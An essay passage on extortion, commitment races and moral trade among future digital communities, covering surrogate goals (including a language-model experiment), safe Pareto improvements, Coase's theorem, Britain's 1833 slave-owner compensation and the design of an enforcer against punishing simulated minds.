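Kokotajlo himself isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. In April 2025, a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that they aren't, because an agent can avoid its opponent's influence by committing before it simulates the opponent. Within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. That would still be useful, since a gap between 5 and 7 is a small clash.

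### Giving threats a harmless target

If some threats will be carried out regardless, it would help if they were threats to do something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld suggested a way to arrange this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it a *surrogate goal*, an added concern that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about.

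Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a woman who fears for her life and decides to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. People can't usually change what they care about in this way, but they may be able to build an AI system with such a goal from the start.

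The paying community could do it as follows:

1. It appoints an AI delegate to answer all demands.
2. It designs the delegate to mind an opportunist burning 1 unit of its own resources, after a refused demand, exactly as much as it minds a year of punishment.
3. It lets opportunists inspect the delegate.
4. An opportunist can now threaten to burn 1 unit instead of spending 1 unit on punishing somebody. The threat costs the same to carry out and is just as likely to succeed.
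5. The delegate pays or refuses as it would have before. If it refuses and the opportunist follows through, the opportunist is 1 unit poorer and nobody has suffered.

Both threats work equally well, so the opportunist has no reason so far to prefer the harmless one. The community could give the opportunist a reason by making the delegate slightly less willing to pay when the threat involves a real victim.

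Surrogate goals don't reduce the payments, as Baumann acknowledges. An opportunist that wins still collects its 6 units to spend as it likes. Payments might even become more common, because someone who would never torture a simulated person may be willing to threaten to burn money. Baumann wants a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. Making them more attractive invites extortion. If the surrogate made them less attractive, extortionists might punish the community for adopting it by harming what it really cares about.

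Private information makes this balance hard to get right. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this as one of two main obstacles, since neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. The delegate must also leave ordinary money-burning alone, so it has to recognise threats and distinguish them from trades. Nobody has managed to do this reliably for communities like the converts.

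A simulated victim distresses all ten communities from the earlier examples. If each community adopts a different surrogate, an opportunist may still prefer to harm a simulated victim, because a single act of cruelty would pressure all ten to pay. The communities would therefore need to choose their surrogates together.

Baumann also suggests a more ambitious version in which the surrogate is something good. A designer might make the delegate dread the opportunist giving 1 unit to a hospital, so that any threat carried out would help the sick. He thinks this version is especially brittle.

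### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios with paired threats. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the paired version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The models were supposed to give in to both threats equally often.

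Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much worse than two other methods, which performed about equally. One was fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the desired responses. The other used three separate prompts to have the model check whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and answer the rewritten message without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its prompt shows that the threat is harmless. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

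In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, an unexpected problem that the researchers had to solve first. For example, a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas might have worked. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models, but they show that the basic behaviour is possible. They don't show whether a suspicious opportunist would believe in it, because the threats in these scenarios came from the experimenters.

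### Improvements that are safe for both sides

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. The surrogate changes only one cell of the opportunist's table, from −1, −10 to −1, 0. The community is better off if that outcome occurs and otherwise no worse off.

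A safe improvement avoids the need to predict how a conflict would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether we should let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The answer depends on how they would play, which might be very hard to know. Alice and Bob may also disagree about this, since each might expect the other to swerve. A safe improvement makes the game's outcomes better without changing anything that affects how they play.

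Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example with payments in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Two players face a game of Chicken in which the second player also has a third move, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would not choose to concede, but conceding creates 8 units that the players could share, whereas the best outcomes of ordinary Chicken create only 6. So they agree to play a *token game*. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding contract turns the two answers into real moves and payments.

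| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves, the second concedes and the first gives back 3 of the 8. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2.

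The contract keeps some crashes because, if it abolished them, daring would be safe and both players would dare. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' choices have the same relative consequences as before. The method assumes that players play two games the same way when the games differ only in this kind of rescaling, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) sets out formally. This seems reasonable for software that maximises expected payoffs, but it might not hold for humans who have just escaped a crash.

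Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other or destroy some of their own payoffs made safe improvements more common and larger than under earlier methods. Payments helped the most, but they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they could then argue over how to divide the benefit. Random games aren't much like extortion, so these frequencies don't show how often a safe improvement would exist between an opportunist and a paying community.

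Another proposal, which seems to suit extortion rather well, uses an outside bettor. The two parties agree that if their commitments clash, they will pay the bettor what they would have lost in the clash instead of letting it happen. In the opportunist's table, the community would pay 10 and the opportunist 1, and nobody would be punished. The bettor buys this claim in advance. If it thinks a clash is 5 percent likely, the claim is worth 0.55, which the two parties split. The community still loses 10 if their commitments clash, so this is worse for its treasury than a surrogate goal. But the community has a real reason to fear a clash, so the opportunist doesn't have to believe that a delegate is unusually averse to burning money.

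The bettor, however, profits from clashes, so it has an incentive to cause them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume it cannot influence the parties. An opportunist could also buy the claim through a friend and then refuse to compromise.

Safe improvements can also lead the parties to take more risks, because clashes do less damage. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might also lock in commitments that rule such improvements out. For example, a community may forbid its delegate ever to change goals, which sounds like a sensible precaution, and unintentionally forbid surrogate goals too.

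### Why believers won't accept a substitute

Surrogate goals work on opportunists because opportunists don't value the suffering they threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the threatened harm as something the threatener wouldn't otherwise be interested in. The believers, however, value a year of an offender's punishment at 2 units, and burning money gives them none of that. They would probably be insulted if someone invited them to destroy some of their own property instead of punishing a murderer.

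The stretchers, who added a century of punishment to raise their price, might accept a surrogate for that century but not for the original one. For converts, a surrogate might work while they are still only pretending to believe that offenders deserve punishment, but it will fail once they actually believe it.

Safe improvements could still help the paying community negotiate with the believers. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation. Each side's program bargains as it normally would, but if the result is wasteful for both sides, the programs replace it with one that both sides prefer. Suppose the community won't pay more than 5 per offender and the believers won't accept less than 7. They could each add a clause under which the believers release 20 of the 100 offenders for 6 each if the limits clash. Each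 side then gains 80 instead of nothing. Either would have gained 300 by accepting the other's limit, so both still have a reason to be flexible.

They have less reason than before, though. Suppose talks used to fail 20 percent of the time, and successful talks give each side 400 on average. With the clause, both sides are worse off if failures rise above 25 percent. The offenders as a group are also worse off above that rate. If 20 of them go free after failed talks and 100 after successful ones, the expected number of releases falls below the previous 80.

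### A bargaining rule that gives threats no weight

Another approach is to change how the parties divide the gains. Many bargaining rules start from what happens if talks fail, which rewards anyone who can make failure worse. If Alice and Bob treat the pressed button as the result of failure and split the gains from avoiding it evenly, Bob owes her $4,750, which leaves each of them $5,250 better off than if she had pressed it. Alice gets almost half of Bob's money for owning a harmful device, though she has produced nothing.

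The ROSE value (short for "random order, surplus extraction") is a rule designed to remove that reward. A writer known as Diffractor proposed it on the forum LessWrong in 2022. In a much simplified version for two parties, a coin toss decides who goes first. The first party takes all the gains from cooperation, but must leave the other as well off as it would have been if the first party had pursued its own interests without trying to influence anybody. The value is the average of the two possible results.

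In the base example, the paying community would set the price at 2 if it went first, and the believers would set it at 10 if they went first. The average is 6, the same as before. An opportunist pursuing its own interests would switch its machines off, so it can't take credit for the absence of punishment, and the price is 0 whoever goes first. Bob likewise owes Alice nothing, because pressing the button wouldn't benefit her.

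The rule assumes that the parties know what each of them would do for its own sake. The buyer can't observe this default option, and a convert can still collect the full price by sincerely adopting a taste for punishment. The rule also assumes that the opportunist accepts it, or at least expects everyone else to insist on it. If the opportunist has already committed to demanding 6, a community following the rule offers nothing, and the result is the same as for any other refusal. The rule gives agents a principled limit on concessions, but if they have chosen different principles, they still face Kokotajlo's war.

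### What executed threats could cost

Even rare failures could do a great deal of harm. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if executed threats used up 1 percent of all future resources. If harms and benefits count equally, the future is worth 98 percent of what it could have been, because the 1 percent spent on threats produces no good and cancels the good produced by another 1 percent. The loss is larger if, as many people think, suffering counts for more than happiness, or the same resources can produce much more suffering than happiness. The middle rows of the table extend the calculation.

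| Weight of harms relative to benefits | Value of the future with 1% spent on executed threats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | −1% |

At a weight of 100, an empty future would have been better. The 1 percent is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that threateners use that share to do as much harm as possible. An extortionist might well do that, since the worst threat it can carry out is often the most persuasive.

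The damage could be even greater on views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, and that don't let the good offset the bad. A suffering-averse community may well hold such a view. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view might be less willing to make threats themselves. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice.

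If surrogate goals worked perfectly, threateners would burn the 1 percent instead of using it to hurt people, and the future would keep 99 percent of its value however much weight one gives to suffering. The believers' punishments would still reduce that value, because they aren't threats.

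## Purchase, prohibition and a shared enforcer

Buying out a community means treating punishment as the community's right, so anyone who wants the punishment to stop has to pay. The shared enforcer could instead ban the punishment, with or without compensating the punishers. Economists have argued since 1960 about how much it matters who is assigned such rights.

### Coase and the two ways to assign the right

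In that year Ronald Coase published "The Problem of Social Cost", about conflicts in which one person's use of a resource harms others. Essential Scholars (2023) describes one of his cases, an 1879 English lawsuit over a London confectioner's heavy machinery. The noise disturbed a doctor next door, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the order need not have silenced the machinery. If running it was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, he could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

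Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, gives numbers for Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops. Each steer does $100 of damage. The rancher earns $50 on his fourth steer and nothing on his fifth. If he has to pay for the damage, he keeps three. If he doesn't have to, the farmer pays him to give up the other two. The herd is the same size either way, as long as rights are clear and it costs nothing to reach and enforce a deal.

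The base example gives a similar result. The table compares each side's position with what it would be if the punishment continued.

| | Punishing community holds the right | Paying community holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders released | 100 | 100 |
| Paying community's gain | 400 | 1,000 |
| Punishing community's gain | 400 | −200 |
| Total | 800 | 800 |

If the paying community holds the right, the punishers would have to buy permission to continue. They would offer at most 2, and the paying community would accept no less than 10, so they wouldn't get it.

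Who holds the right matters most when the punishing community refuses to sell. Suppose it values a year of punishment at 15. If it holds the right, it turns down the paying community's offer of 10 and goes on punishing. If the paying community holds the right, Coase's reasoning suggests that the punishers could buy permission for about 12. But people who can afford only 10 to prevent a year of torture might refuse 1,000 to allow it, and then the punishment would stop.

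Economists also disagree about how far the theorem applies to the real world. According to Medema (2020), some would make it the default for policy, while one critic said it applies only in a "fairyland" without transaction costs. A buyer who has to search every data centre for hidden copies would face high transaction costs.

### Paying people not to build stables

In nineteenth-century Illinois, courts decided whether a livery stable was a nuisance only after it had opened. Kelly explains how people in Chicago exploited this by buying empty lots in residential areas, threatening to build stables there, and making the neighbours pay a steep price to buy them out. The rule gave builders a right to cause a stable's smell until a court stopped them, and that right was valuable even to people who didn't want to run a stable. A San Francisco newspaper reported a similar scheme involving a brothel.

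Medema (2016) reports that Stanislaw Wellisz objected to Coase's approach in 1964, suggesting that people could threaten to start harmful businesses to collect bribes. Others soon added that the payments would attract new firms, as pollution subsidies can. Coase had acknowledged in 1960 that people might threaten harm to improve their bargaining position.

The argument over extortion went on through the 1970s. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that each author's verdict on the theorem depended on how he modelled it. In a model where bargaining is free and everyone knows everything, the neighbours pay, nobody builds a stable, and the only effect is a transfer of money, which an economist who cares only about total resources could call efficient. Kelly replies that opportunists spend time and money making their threats credible, and that potential victims spend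 more on protecting themselves. With simulated victims, the waste is much worse than an empty lot, because the obvious way to make the threat credible is to start torturing somebody.

Giving the right to the paying community would stop this scam but allow the reverse. A community with a veto over anything it finds cruel could declare its neighbours' video games cruel and then sell its permission. Making the offender's protection a right that nobody can sell would be safer.

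### The person left out of the deal

The doctor and the farmer could bargain for themselves. A simulated offender has far more at stake than either community, but he isn't a party to the sale. Suppose he would pay 1,000 units to avoid a year of punishment if he had them, but he owns nothing. The community punishing him values the punishment at 15, so it refuses the paying community's offer of 10, and no price would suit both. An economist who counts only what people can pay would call this outcome efficient.

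Coase also stressed that a harm depends on what both parties do. Friedman, in *Implications of Coase for Law*, imagines a steel mill that does $100,000 of damage a year to the land downwind. The mill could stop polluting for $80,000, but the landowners could replace their summer cottages with trees for $50,000. So the cheapest solution may be for the victims to change how they use their land.

A simulated offender can't escape the punishment, but the paying community can, in a sense, escape its own loss by training itself not to care, as Fred's analyst recommended. That would remove the community's loss from the calculation while the offender suffered exactly as before.

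In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many groups overcame discrimination by persuading, protesting and striking on their own behalf. They warn that this may not work for digital minds, because people could design them never to complain. A simulated offender would probably complain, but perhaps only his jailers would hear him, and they could edit his file.

The enforcer could appoint a guardian to negotiate for the simulated offender and veto contracts on his behalf. The guardian would accept almost any price, but might refuse terms that deleted the offender or left his file with the seller. People whom opportunists haven't created yet also need a guardian, who would sometimes want to block a payment that the offender's guardian wanted to arrange.

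### A regulated market

If the enforcer allows purchases, it could still restrict who may sell. Krauss would let people sell only if they are morally indifferent to what they give up. If eating meat is worth $50 to such a seller and a vegetarian would pay $100 to stop him, both gain when he sells his legal freedom to eat it. Krauss argues that the sale is also a moral improvement, because the buyer thinks it makes the world better and the seller doesn't think it makes the world worse.

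The argument fails if the seller sees any moral reason for what he does, even one that falls short of a duty. The market therefore excludes both duty-based retributivists and those like Moore.

The limit lets in opportunists but also more promising sellers, such as a community that inherited its grandparents' prisoners and goes on punishing them out of habit. This community has no moral view about whether the prisoners deserve it, but it would continue even if nobody offered to pay it to stop. It would probably stop for very little money, and the payment would free people who would otherwise have gone on suffering.

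Krauss would rely on *abuse of right*, the doctrine behind the spite-fence rulings, to stop extortion. He gives two other reasons not to worry too much about it. If the market flourished, courts and legislatures would come under pressure to ban whatever was still legal. And opportunists exploit many other areas of law that nobody wants to abolish. These reasons are fairly reassuring about meat, since there is a limit to how much one person can buy and throw away. They are less reassuring about victims who cost 1 unit each to copy, because a single opportunist whom the courts missed could cause more suffering than all the honest sales prevented.

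The market would also allow purchases that a community paying to stop punishment would hate. Krauss's environmentalists may pay indifferent people to start recycling. By the same logic, retributivists could pay an indifferent community to start punishing offenders. A regulator could forbid this only by deciding which moral views people may use the market to promote.

One of Krauss's milder proposals is that vegetarians could pay meat-eaters to read a book or watch a documentary about farming, in the hope of changing their minds. The paying community could similarly pay believers to spend an hour talking to the people they punish. This may suit the believers better than a sale would, since no one has to act against their conscience. The fee depends on the number of listeners, so an opportunist can't earn more by making more victims.

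### How Britain paid the slave owners

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies, it compensated the owners whether or not they wanted to sell. The Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, provides for "a reasonable Compensation" for the loss of their right to the slaves' services. Parliament let the Treasury borrow £20 million to pay it. According to the encyclopedia article *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, owners' claims covered about 800,000 enslaved people, an average of about £25 per person.

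Earlier laws had made it harder for owners to inflate their claims. Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807, so owners could not lawfully bring in more captives from Africa. An Act of 1819 set up a central register of enslaved people in Britain, and colonies kept their own. A St Vincent law, transcribed by UNB Libraries, required a public list of the names and descriptions of everyone held in slavery there. Officials therefore already had a list of the people covered when Parliament offered owners compensation.

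The Act's pricing rules were also quite careful. Under the Irish Statute Book text, the commissioners had to divide the £20 million among nineteen colonies according to the number of registered slaves in each and their average price over the eight years to the end of 1830. So owners gained nothing by bidding up prices afterwards. The commissioners could summon witnesses, and they had to deduct the value of anyone held in slavery illegally. No money could go to a colony until it had passed adequate laws to put abolition into effect.

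The fixed total limited what fraud could cost the Treasury. An owner who exaggerated his claim took money from other owners, who had some reason to object. Even so, the National Archives, which holds many of the forms, warns that the gap between what owners claimed and the reality on their estates "may have been huge".

The Act also abolished slavery "utterly and for ever" from 1 August 1834 and made children born afterwards free, so an owner who had taken the money could not lawfully acquire more people and ask Parliament to pay for their release too. But the ban did not cover the East India Company's territories, Ceylon or Saint Helena, as the text in Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies* shows. A punishing community could similarly try to escape a ban by moving its machines beyond the enforcer's reach.

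### Who got the money, and who did not

Under the Act, compensation could be claimed by owners, their creditors, people who had inherited an interest in a slave, and people who drew annuities from one. The Act gave the slaves no money. According to IALS (2021), children under six became free in 1834, but the others were "apprentices" until midnight on 31 July 1838. Field workers could owe their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid labour a week, so the slaves' own labour was in effect part of the compensation. An apprentice could buy an early discharge, even if the employer objected, by paying the assessed value of the remaining work.

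Owners still complained. The writer of one letter in The National Archives asks, "is it just that the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer". In an article in Black Agenda Report, the Jamaican campaigner Ras Iyah V says the British royal family still owes an enormous debt for centuries of enslavement. Slaves in Jamaica received no compensation, according to the article. Because of how the government financed the payments to owners, it did not finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015, when its taxpayers included descendants of the enslaved people it had not compensated.

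One objection is that the money went to the wrong people. Another is that by compensating owners for a lost "right", Parliament treated them as though they had been entitled to it. The best defence of paying the owners is that they and their allies were powerful enough to delay abolition, and every year of delay was another year of slavery for hundreds of thousands of people. That does not justify leaving the slaves out of the compensation.

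A compensated ban on punishment could pay both. It would have to provide for the offenders anyway, because a freed mind needs a computer to run on. If running a mind costs about 1 unit a year, as it does for the opportunists, the 100 freed offenders will need about 100 units a year.

A compulsory purchase could still be much cheaper than a buy-out. Suppose the believers would always have held 100 offenders, and money earns 5 percent a year. Paying them 600 a year forever is equivalent to paying 12,000 now. Compensating them only for their loss of 200 a year would cost 4,000 now, or 40 per offender. The price is lower because the believers can't refuse, so the buyer doesn't have to share the gains with them.

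But a lump sum of 40 would tempt opportunists to make victims in advance, as a second cut-off date would. A victim made five years early, at a cost of 5, is profitable if her chance of qualifying is better than one in eight. The enforcer would therefore have to close its register before anyone expected compensation. A fixed fund of 4,000 would limit what the buyer pays, but if opportunists got 100 invented victims onto the list, the believers' payment for each real offender would fall to 20.

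### Four regimes compared

The enforcer has at least four options.

| Regime | Existing victims freed | Incentive to create more | Respect for self-government | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free purchase | Those whose punishers will sell | Strong | High, since nobody has to sell | Whether sellers have stopped, and would have continued without payment |
| Regulated purchase | Fewer, since some willing sellers don't qualify | Weaker, if the regulator can spot opportunists | Fairly high | The same, plus sellers' motives |
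| Prohibition without payment | All that the enforcer can find | None from lawful payments | Low | What every large computer is running |
| Compensation, then prohibition | All that the enforcer can find | Strong before the register closes, weak afterwards | Low, but the punishers receive something | The same as for prohibition, plus a register and a price |

The two regimes that end in a ban avoid the problem that has caused the most trouble, telling a believer from an opportunist. Under a ban, it doesn't matter what the seller would have done without a buyer or whether a convert is sincere. Kelly objects that bans also stop useful activities that involve no opportunism, such as stables that people need. The paying community would not consider sincere punishment useful, though the believers would.

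However, a ban needs far more inspection than a purchase. A buyer only has to check the communities it pays, while an enforcer has to check everyone indefinitely, including communities that have never punished anybody.

A ban doesn't necessarily end extortion either. Kidnapping is illegal almost everywhere, and people still pay ransoms. An opportunist that can hide its machines may threaten to punish someone illegally, and a paying community that can't rely on the enforcer will still have to choose between paying and letting the punishment happen.

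On these criteria, compensation followed by a ban looks best if the enforcer is competent and can close the register without warning. If it has to give warning, a ban without compensation is safer, though the believers will have more reason to resist it. Without a reliable enforcer, only the two kinds of purchase are available, and regulation is worth having only if somebody can judge motives better than the buyer can.

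### What the enforcer would have to do

Nobody has published a detailed plan for such an enforcer, so what follows is inferred from the problems above. The enforcer would first need to register the existing offenders, recording for each one the crime, the date the sentence began, the machine holding the offender, and the number of copies. A digital fingerprint of an offender's file would help only while he was paused, since the file changes whenever he thinks.

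Some communities would leave copies off the list. Britain paid nothing for people held illegally, so their owners had no reason to admit to holding them. If the enforcer also fined communities that came forward late, a community hiding a victim would do best to keep hiding her. If it paid for late surrenders, opportunists would create victims in order to surrender them. An amnesty with neither a fine nor a payment seems the least bad option.

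The enforcer would also have to control the creation of new minds, much as Parliament crudely limited the supply of new slaves by banning the slave trade. It might license every new mind and require chip makers to build hardware that refuses to run an unlicensed one. This assumes that the hardware can distinguish minds from other software, such as weather models. Licensing would also burden people who have nothing to do with punishment. For example, parents in a community whose members all live on computers would need the enforcer's permission to have a child.

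Someone would then have to verify each release. Inspectors, like a private buyer, would have trouble knowing whether the seller was telling the truth, but they could search the seller's other machines without permission. They should probably take custody of the offender's file.

A ban on punishing simulated offenders would make it easier to penalize threats, because anyone who says "pay me or I will punish her" would be threatening to commit a crime, whatever their motives. Without a ban, the enforcer has to distinguish a believer's offer from an opportunist's threat. If buyers always pay 6 and the enforcer catches half of the people who make demands, a fine of 12 removes the expected profit. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be 60.

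It should catch more opportunists than believers, because an opportunist has to tell somebody about the victim to get paid, while a believer can punish in secret for as long as the hardware lasts. But a community that feared for a victim might not report a demand for payment, just as families may have hidden kidnappings under Italy's ransom law.

### The case against an enforcer

An inspector may have to examine every process on a machine to find one hidden victim. If the machine also runs ordinary citizens, the inspector could read their thoughts. An automated inspector would help protect their privacy, as long as nobody can change what it looks for. The paying community might accept inspection because it has no victims to hide, but may change its mind if a later enforcer looks for something else.

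An enforcer that can pause any computer and read any file could itself extort everyone at once, and nobody would be able to stop it. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse regard concentrated power as an obstacle to a good future, because a small group is less likely to include people with the correct moral view. Spreading the power among many people wouldn't remove every danger. Under majority rule, they point out, a majority could ban things that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly.

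They also write that it is "not obvious" that communities would agree to, and keep to, a legal system that reliably prevents the most damaging threats.

Agreement with the believers looks possible. They would lose 200 a year under an unpaid ban, so they should join if the enforcer's protection against theft and invasion is worth more than that to them. This assumes they would give up their principles in exchange for protection, which those with a duty-based view might not. Opportunists are harder to persuade. One that expects to make 5 on each of a million victims has little reason to sign unless somebody pays it to, and paying it would reward the ability to make threats. The best time to agree on a ban is therefore before anyone has built that ability, when they would lose almost nothing by forgoing it.

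A deal may also not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the outcome of bargaining depends on who has power and on what would happen without a deal, and that both can change. A community that signed when it was weak may want to renegotiate once it owns half the world's computer chips. An enforcer needs to be stronger than that community to hold it to the agreement, but a stronger enforcer is also a greater threat to everyone else.

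### What the believers would say

The believers object that a ban would settle the question of desert against them, whereas moral trade appealed to them because it didn't require anyone to decide who was right. They can accept rules against theft and invasion because those rules protect their community from others, but this ban would stop them from doing what they consider justice to their own criminals on their own machines. Compensation wouldn't satisfy those who regard punishment as a duty, and would only make the ban look like a bribe they weren't allowed to refuse.

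They could also ask the paying community to imagine being outvoted. If retributivists were in the majority, the same enforcer could require every community to make its murderers suffer and inspect the paying community's prisons to check that they were unpleasant enough.

Opponents can reply that self-government has never been a convincing defence for what slave owners did to slaves, and that owning the machine a person runs on gives no more right to torture them than owning a plantation did. The believers will answer that the slaves were innocent and their prisoners are not. That is a real difference, but it matters only if guilt can justify this much suffering, which is what the two communities disagree about.

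A narrower rule might avoid some of the conflict. *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), as IALS describes it, concerned the right of an enslaved person on English soil not to be forcibly taken to Jamaica for sale. The paying community could similarly free any simulated offender whose file reached its own machines, without governing other communities' machines. This respects self-government, but few offenders would get out. And if someone smuggled in a copy of a file, the copy would be freed while the original went on suffering.

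The enforcer could limit punishment instead of banning it, for example by forbidding any sentence longer than a human lifetime. Many retributivists could accept that, since they think punishment should be proportionate. But a limit would still require inspectors in every data centre, and it would overrule the people who want offenders to suffer forever. Those people are the least likely to accept payment to stop and probably the most likely to hide a copy of an offender.
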